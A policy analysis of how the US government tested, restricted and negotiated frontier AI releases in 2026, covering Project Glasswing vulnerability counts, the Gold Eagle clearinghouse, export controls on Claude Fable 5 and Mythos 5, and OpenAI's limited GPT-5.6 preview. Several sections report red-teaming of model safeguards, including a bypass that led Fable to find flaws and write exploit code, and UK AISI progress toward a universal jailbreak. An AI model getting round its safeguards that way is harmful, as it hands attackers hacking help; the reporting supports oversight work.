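The best evidence about warning defenders comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave about 50 organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

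### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Finding flaws was the quick part of the work. By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser.

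Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can reuse their code, and many rely on volunteer maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) shared the company's first public count with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May (day 45) | 2 November (day 209) |
|---|---|---|
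| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days. By November those 90 days had passed for all of the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that first group, 967 of the reports would have had no patch. Some of those didn't need one, since Anthropic had sent many reports without checking them first, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

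The partners' numbers are bigger, but there is a similar gap between flaws found and patches released. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported on 6 October that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reported more than 9,300 patches released so far, including those for flaws Anthropic found itself. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, although one patch can fix several flaws. The partner data came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

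Outsiders have questioned these figures. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger when Anthropic's headline figure was 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By November the ledger showed 217 fixes, against a headline figure of 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the terms but doesn't explain the gap. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company expects people to trust it without seeing the details.

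The flaws may also be less dangerous than they first looked. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

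These are good reasons to doubt the scale of the danger, but fixes still arrive slowly. Even if half of the 5,087 open-source reports were worthless, maintainers would have patched only about a quarter of the rest after seven months.

### Fourteen, 30 and 90 days

Before users are protected from a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, check that no fix exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to write and test a patch, and users have to install it. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce, check and report the flaws it finds in open-source software, but it still describes human review as the step that limits the pace. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

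Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average presumably covers those 75, so the average for all 530 will probably be much longer.

The software industry customarily publishes a flaw's details 90 days after its discovery. If a patch comes sooner, the details usually follow about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. Suppose testers using a model from Halden, the invented company from earlier, find a flaw in hospital software on 10 March. They confirm and report it by 17 March, and the maintainer releases a patch on 31 March. By custom, the details would stay private until 15 May. Hospitals get six weeks to install the patch, which is close to the custom, if Halden keeps the model with trusted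 partners until 12 May, but only one day if it opens the model to everyone on 1 April.

On these figures, a 14-day window is long enough to write an average patch only if the flaw is reported on the first day, and it leaves no time to install the patch. Thirty days is enough to fix a few of the worst flaws and start installing the patches. Ninety days matches the customary disclosure deadline, but the Glasswing numbers suggest that many open-source flaws would still be unfixed by then.

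Releasing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new code. Defenders then have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Google's security researchers found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). The 45-day period for installing patches was set when attackers were slower, so it may now be too long.

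Companies that fix their own code move much faster than volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic reported that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and that they were this fast largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. A short window is therefore much more useful to a bank repairing its own software than to the many users of a small open-source library.

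Some defences do not depend on any particular patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and complete logs, which help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Officials can recommend these as soon as they get notice, without waiting for test results.

Extending the notice period for one model also adds less time than it appears to, because open-weight models may soon match its abilities. In UK AISI's comparison, open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models in cyber ability. If that lag holds, attackers could get an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November, whatever Anthropic does with its own model.

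### The clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to confirm flaws, rank them for repair, and stop different teams from searching the same code. The administration announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 42 days after the order. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before", as quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

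A month later CISA launched the software behind it. The software takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, an existing system for coordinating disclosure. Analysts at the CERT Coordination Center, part of a federally funded institute at Carnegie Mellon University, can then contact whoever maintains the affected software.

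According to CyberScoop, the White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving information and prioritising patches. Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the clearinghouse would do much to find or confirm flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, she thought, reports could wait weeks or months. A six-week wait would be longer than the whole 30-day access window. Luta Security also says on its website that a disclosure programme needs the internal capacity to process reports.

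The clearinghouse also depends on companies choosing to report. Anthropic promised in June to take part, but most researchers will probably keep reporting directly to the software's maker. A 2015 law gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats, but its core protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

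The experts were more hopeful about using it to spread warnings. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and it can tell a utility that can't patch its old control systems what to do instead. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, considered this a really important role for government. Warnings would also suit a notification window well, because a short, specific warning takes much less time than a patch.

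The public evidence doesn't show whether Gold Eagle is working. The official announcements describe activity rather than flaws fixed. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to record a baseline at the start so people could judge the results later. Anthropic's November figures suggest the clearinghouse has not ended the shortage of human reviewers, at least for open-source software.

### The price of a head start

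Early access gives trusted partners an advantage over everyone else. One bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and banks outside the programme couldn't use the model. Partners can also use their head start in marketing. In 2014 a few companies learned of the Heartbleed flaw early and advertised that they were already protected, while the makers of Linux systems were unprepared. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relays this example from Akamai, an internet security company.

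Anthropic reduced this advantage by letting partners share what they found. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners previously had to keep findings within their own organisations but can now pass them to other security teams, regulators, maintainers and the press under the usual disclosure rules. This helps more defenders but also increases the number of people holding information that could leak.

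The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of partners. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance that at least one of *n* partners does so is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 39% for 50 partners and 87% for 200, roughly the sizes of Glasswing in April and June. The 1% is invented, and the risk differs between real partners, but the calculation shows how a leak can be likely even when all 200 organisations are careful.

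Leaks happen in the existing system for sharing flaws. It relies on embargoes, which are promises to keep details private until an agreed date and have no legal force. In October 2026 somebody posted details of a flaw called php2shell a day early, and a batch of Linux flaws went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. Akamai complained that a researcher then published a reconstruction of php2shell before a patch existed, and that attempts to exploit the flaw began before most administrators knew about it. The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors, lasted almost six months before it collapsed six days early in 2018.

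The clearinghouse adds to this risk by collecting lists of unpatched flaws in one place, and Moussouris called that "a juicy target for adversaries".

Developers can limit the risk by giving partners different levels of access. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. Security teams and open-source maintainers can apply for the first, which covers defensive work. The second adds authorised attacks on test targets and requires stronger login security. The third has the fewest restrictions and is reserved for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic and the US government vet the members of this group together. This is more sensible than giving every partner the same access, but a 30-day window would have to leave time for the vetting.

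### Who decides in Washington

The second job, reaching an official decision, involves many offices. The June order lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" but doesn't specify which office to contact. CAISI is the industry's main contact, but in the ten weeks to 30 June Anthropic also dealt with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and national-security agencies, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

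Somebody then has to interpret the result. The NSA can say how a model scored on the classified benchmark, but CISA knows more about civilian networks and the Treasury knows more about banks. The developer may not see all the evidence, and if none of its staff have security clearances, it could be told that its model crossed the threshold but not why. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise companies to make sure they have staff with clearances.

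Officials also lack an agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could somebody else discover it?

A shared scale would save time because officials and the developer could argue about a score rather than what counts as serious. But Anthropic has an interest in which jailbreaks count as minor, so the government should have its own testers check the scores.

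Before designating a covered frontier model, the NSA director must also consult the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The order names nobody to decide whether a bad result should lead to a request for delay. The Office of the National Cyber Director seems most likely to make such a request, since it made September's request about British testing. No particular official has to sign a voluntary request, but a binding order must come from one with the legal power to issue it, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

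A request can still influence companies. Levi and colleagues note that a company that stays out of the process could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

The shortage of money affects this stage too. CAISI's $10 million a year has to pay for people who test models and explain the results to other agencies, often for several models at once. Three came out on 22 September alone. The new duties in the June order were "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order also directed agencies to hire cybersecurity specialists more widely and to look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, but a president can't create a new budget by order. Anthropic has offered engineers and computing power for government testing, which would help but would make the testers more dependent on a company they are supposed to check.

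UK AISI is better funded and closer to ministers, but they too could only ask the developer for a delay.

### Fifty-six days

The Mythos episode shows how quickly the government acted in one case. Trump signed the June order 56 days after Anthropic disclosed the model, and the framework was final by 3 August, 118 days after the disclosure. About two weeks of the 56 days passed after Trump postponed the signing, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

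Washington could probably respond to a dangerous model in less than two months. The government spent that time making a policy, which is slower than applying one. Officials had to settle which agency would lead, how long the access window would last and whether companies could refuse, and the people involved disagreed about much of this. Once a policy settles those questions, an official who gets a new test result can compare it with an existing threshold and call people who already know their roles.

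A routine decision would therefore probably take less than the 56 days, but other decisions could take longer. An ambiguous result could start a new argument between agencies, and a president could postpone a decision on one model as he postponed the order. The government can also act very quickly. On 12 June it used existing powers to put export controls on two Anthropic models three days after their release.

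For a 30-day window, the more useful figure is the number of days left after testing. If the testers report on day 26, officials have four days to understand the result, consult each other and make a request, and the developer needs some of that time to respond. To give officials a full week, the testers would have to finish by day 23, in the middle of retesting the final version. The government could save some time by agreeing beforehand who makes the request and which findings should prompt one.

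## Two releases the United States government restricted in June 2026

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to write the framework for Executive Order 14409's 30-day window. Before that deadline, officials restricted two releases. On 12 June they ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier. Later that month they asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6 from the public.

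### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public. If a user asked about certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing.

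| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch | Days since the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 0 | – |
| 12 June | The directive arrives and Anthropic withdraws both models | 3 | 0 |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 21 | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide | 22 | 19 |

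Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm Washington time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a short message every minute, and the answers stopped at 9:59pm. Anthropic therefore took a little over four and a half hours to withdraw a model that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

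The United States government probably asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily before restricting it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relayed a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted such requests. Bove gave no date for them, but they would have had little point once the model was offline.

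Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the controls (Fortune, 2026). The administration did not seem to want a long ban. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*.

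On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, so the version with weaker safeguards returned first. That order is understandable because officials knew which organisations would use Mythos, whereas Fable was open to the public.

### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

The directive used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company could be sure of complying only by shutting out everyone.

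Anthropic's business customers made the problem harder because they would also have had to check their own staff and systems. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that a company could make a "deemed export" if its foreign employees or contractors used a controlled model. A deemed export is a transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner that the law treats as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. Indirect use could also count, such as when internal software automatically sends employees' requests to the model.

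With a few weeks' warning, Anthropic might have been able to keep the models running for a list of American organisations that had done these checks. The government allowed a similar arrangement for Mythos 5 two weeks later. The lack of notice made the order's effect much broader in practice than its wording required.

### What the government saw before launch

The government seems to have known about the launch in advance. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. The launch announcement also described the release of Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners as a collaboration with the US government.

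These are Anthropic's claims. The company did not say how many of the hours were the government's, what day officials got access, or whether they tested the final version. It also did not mention any objection from officials before launch.

According to InfoQ, Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in early testing. Nobody had completed one by launch, including outside researchers who spent more than 1,000 hours trying in a bug bounty program, which pays people for finding flaws.

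Amazon researchers found the problem that led to the directive, a narrower way around Fable's safeguards. InfoQ relayed reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about it. If Anthropic's account of the earlier tests is right, weeks of government access did not prevent a dispute three days after launch. More days or more testers might have helped. Amazon was an obvious candidate to test Fable's safeguards before release because it has a large security team and was already a Glasswing partner.

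### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. The company sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It argues that the bypass got through only this margin and did not give users any of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

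This is a strong argument if the tests were fair, since attackers gain little from a bypass that gives them what they can already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back. It also didn't mention the exploit code until 30 June. Its first account, on 12 June, described only the discovery of a few simple flaws that were already known.

The government explained itself much less. Anthropic said that the directive gave no specific details of the national-security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the bypass. Bove reported that the administration said it feared hostile actors could get around the guardrails. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

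Officials may have worried that if one bypass of Fable's safeguards had appeared within days, a worse one might follow. Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't address that worry. The safeguards were all that kept the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. On that view, the first bypass mattered as a warning about the safeguards, even if it did little harm itself.

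Independent opinion partly supports both sides. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that there is no foolproof way to stop people using AI models for harmful tasks, and that the problem is not unique to Anthropic. This supports Anthropic's complaint that nobody could release a new model if a narrow bypass were enough to force a recall. It also means officials had reason to doubt any developer's safeguards, including Fable's.

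The most relevant technical opinion comes from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the agency that imposed the controls. Its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If they thought this highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department required better ones. But Anthropic is reporting the results of a test of its own safeguards, so the exact wording deserves little weight.

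It is also unclear whether the government treated developers consistently. OpenAI's 22 June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model whose hacking abilities rival those of Mythos, met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI announced the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, so officials may have worried less about the public misusing the model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the action against Fable was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe.

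### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new filter as part of the settlement that restored access to Fable. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often than before during users' ordinary coding and debugging.

On 30 June the company also made several commitments to the US government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
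- Its own technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- Officials will see its reports on threats before it publishes them.

The promise to share safeguards is useful because testers have sometimes had to work without the final ones, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5. But Anthropic did not commit to a minimum number of days, or to waiting for the results before releasing a model. It also seems to have kept the right to decide which models count as a material advance. These commitments gave UK AISI nothing, which may be why they did not prevent the dispute over Mythos 5.1 in September.

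### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release a family of three models called GPT-5.6, of which Sol was the most capable.

- **24 June:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff that the release will start with a small group of partners because the government has asked for this, according to The Information.
- **25 June:** the request becomes public.
- **26 June:** the limited preview begins.
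- **7 July:** OpenAI announces that the public release will be on 9 July.
- **9 July:** the models become available to everyone, 13 days after the preview began.

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and what the models could do, but did not say how far in advance.

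OpenAI agreed reluctantly, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others, and said it was complying because this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

About 20 organisations got the preview. Quartz (2026) reported on a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. Steptoe noted that the list of organisations was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. A security company that wanted to use Sol to protect its customers had no obvious official to ask and no criteria to meet.

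CAISI tested the models during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He said OpenAI had made "many changes" in the process but did not say what they were.

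Outsiders don't know what the changes were, so they can't judge whether the 13 days made GPT-5.6 safer. OpenAI had concluded before the preview that Sol was below the "critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety policy. In tests involving the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also said it had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the safeguards. CAISI may have found something OpenAI had missed, or the changes may have been fairly small.

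Altman seemed satisfied afterwards. He told CNBC that government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next release to go more smoothly.

### Comparing the two restrictions

The two restrictions lasted for similar lengths of time but had quite different effects on the people using the models. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and went without Fable for 19 days.

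Fable's customers lost a tool they had already started to use, on a Friday evening and with almost no warning, whereas GPT-5.6's future customers had to wait for access. Acting before launch was also better for security in principle, since nobody outside the preview could misuse GPT-5.6 in the meantime. Anyone who had used Fable for an attack between 9 and 12 June would have kept the results, although Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a concerning jailbreak that led to harm.

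Officials had a more specific reason for restricting Fable than for restricting GPT-5.6, though it may have been a weak one. They had a report that others could examine and that Anthropic could address by building a filter. For GPT-5.6, they cited security concerns and wanted time to test the model. OpenAI could not know in advance what would satisfy them, and a request for testing time has no clear end point if the tests are inconclusive.

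A formal order is easier to challenge than a request because it has a text, a legal basis and an official responsible for it. Anthropic complied with the directive but publicly disputed it. OpenAI had less to dispute because it had formally agreed to the preview.

Both companies also lost revenue. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If this period lasts three months, 13 days is about a seventh of it and 19 days about a fifth. These are upper estimates of the share of revenue lost, since OpenAI could still sell to its preview partners and some customers presumably used an older model instead. Each company's main American rival was also restricted for part of that time, so neither fell as far behind as it would have if it had been the only one restricted.

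Anthropic was also worried because it was preparing to go public, and investors now had to consider that the government might switch off its best product. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, since the company's share offering in November was the largest in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

### Was the voluntary process now a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration had created a de facto licensing system. It says no single step did this, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a restriction it did not want, and the center thinks Anthropic's treatment influenced that decision.

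Ball reached a similar conclusion from the other side of politics in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. When Trump signed the order, Ball had argued that it would lead to involuntary licensing, and he considered the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases proof. His main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements for a licence. He thought even the administration did not know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Ball has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he now has a personal interest in the question.

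The administration rejected this description. After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for its public launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that all testing and meetings were voluntary, and cited the order's clause against mandatory licensing.

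This may well be right about the law on GPT-5.6, since nobody has pointed to an order that would have stopped OpenAI from launching on 26 June. It is much less convincing about what happened. According to Smillie, OpenAI itself said the government had given it a green light. And the decision about Fable clearly did not rest entirely with Anthropic, which had to withdraw a model it wanted to keep selling.

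"Licensing" doesn't quite describe these restrictions either, because under ordinary licensing every company needs approval before it can sell and can read the rules for getting it. Anthropic released Fable without such approval, and OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5-Cyber met little resistance. Neither June case went through the order's 30-day process, because the agencies had not finished writing the framework. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how that process works, but better evidence that officials can hold back a release without it.

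Ball's earlier phrase, "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", is more accurate. *Government control of AI has begun*, a Transformer article about a White House request to Anthropic, quoted it. The article argued that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and that the government's leverage came from the threat of a worse relationship. Informal pressure of this kind can be harder for a developer to deal with than a real licence, which would normally come with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal.

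In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how the process could become compulsory without anyone ordering it. Developers have a commercial reason to take part because the government helps choose the trusted partners, and they have to ask whether a model is covered because the benchmark is classified. Reddy also considers that, if nothing forces developers to come forward, one could decline, bet that the government won't escalate, and make the framework irrelevant. He thinks this is unlikely after what happened in June.

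The best test of whether a request is voluntary is for a company to refuse it, and Anthropic may already have done so. If Politico is right that the requests to withdraw Fable came before the directive, Anthropic refused and the government then used a legal power to get the same result. OpenAI would have had good reason to expect similar treatment, whatever officials told it about the request being voluntary. But one case doesn't establish a rule, and the administration might have been more patient with another company because it was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic.

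### Later releases

The evidence is patchy on whether officials continued to control releases as they did in June. It is unclear whether they asked for delays to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released Astra in stages in September, but that doesn't prove the government asked it to. Anthropic, for example, chose to limit Mythos Preview in April because of its own concerns about misuse.

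Claude Fable 5.1 was on Anthropic's platform for government customers by 9 September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Mythos 5.1 looks more like the June cases because only American organisations could use it at first, but Anthropic did not say whether officials had asked for that limit.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported the White House's September request about British testing. The request concerned who tested first and did not include postponing the companies' launches.

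Anthropic itself chose the clearest later delay. On 30 November Amodei said the company would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safety guardrails. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also longer than the public waited for Fable and GPT-5.6 combined.

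## What legal power the United States has to delay a release

No federal statute in force in early December 2026 requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. By contrast, a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and a new airliner design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. Bills that would create a similar requirement for general-purpose AI have not become law.

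No statute mentions the release of frontier models, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide authority to delay one, since its section on frontier models disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress fairly concluded that the president had taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. But when officials restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, they did rely on a statute, an export-control law that Congress had passed for other purposes. Any official who wants to delay a release has to adapt an existing power in much the same way.

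### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before goods, software or technology leave the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. For most controls, a company checks its product and the destination country against a public list. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May.

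BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce had already used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Wilfully breaking a licence requirement can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, so a company has good reason to comply with a letter before contesting it.

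A letter is therefore the fastest way for the government to impose a binding restriction. Commerce can send one before a launch as easily as after it, provided officials know the model is coming. The restriction can last as long as Commerce chooses. In June, the restriction on Anthropic ended only when the department wrote again to say the company no longer needed a licence, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

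### The provisions behind the June directive

Early commentators had to guess at the directive's legal basis, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited two provisions:

- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the 2018 act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
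- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22**, part of the regulations, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Section 4817 helps Commerce in one respect, because it lists informing a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control. But the section applies to technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. It is unclear whether officials ever put Anthropic's models through that process.

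The other provision doesn't fit the letter well. It covers spies and soldiers from a short list of countries, while the directive shut out every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign national.

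### Is using a model an export?

The rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit this definition most clearly, since they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computers could run a copy. But Anthropic kept Fable's weights on its servers and never gave them to users, so a control on weights alone would mostly have affected its foreign employees, some of whom it might have needed to fix the problem.

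Commerce could instead try to control the model's answers. An answer that contains the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool might count as controlled technology. This theory could justify blocking those answers, but the letter named two whole models and did not identify any controlled item they would help to make.

That leaves access to the running model, which the directive cut off. The deemed-export rule covers foreign nationals inside the United States, but only if someone releases controlled technology to them. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology, because the technology itself stays hidden. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

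BIS had also said in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which remained on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill suggests its supporters thought BIS lacked this authority, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt.

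Commerce could reasonably reply that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that computers run. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary users and less so for an account that sends millions of suspicious questions, but Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block such accounts without shutting out everyone else.

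Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing before the letter became public. Based on the letter's published text, Commerce had a decent case for controlling the weights and for keeping the models from foreign intelligence services, but a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign user.

### Published models and domestic releases

The regulations don't cover software or technology that a developer has published, which roughly means made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review describes this exclusion as a plausible defence for Anthropic. That defence seems doubtful for a hosted model such as Fable, because customers could buy its answers but couldn't obtain or share the model itself.

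The exclusion is much more useful to a developer of open weights. Once the developer posts the weights on a public website, they count as published, and Commerce loses its main power over them. It is less clear whether a letter could stop the developer from posting them. Commerce has narrowed the exclusion before, for some encryption software and for files that tell a machine how to make gun parts, and it could write a similar exception for weights. Until it does, its export power is weakest over open-weight releases, which can't be reversed.

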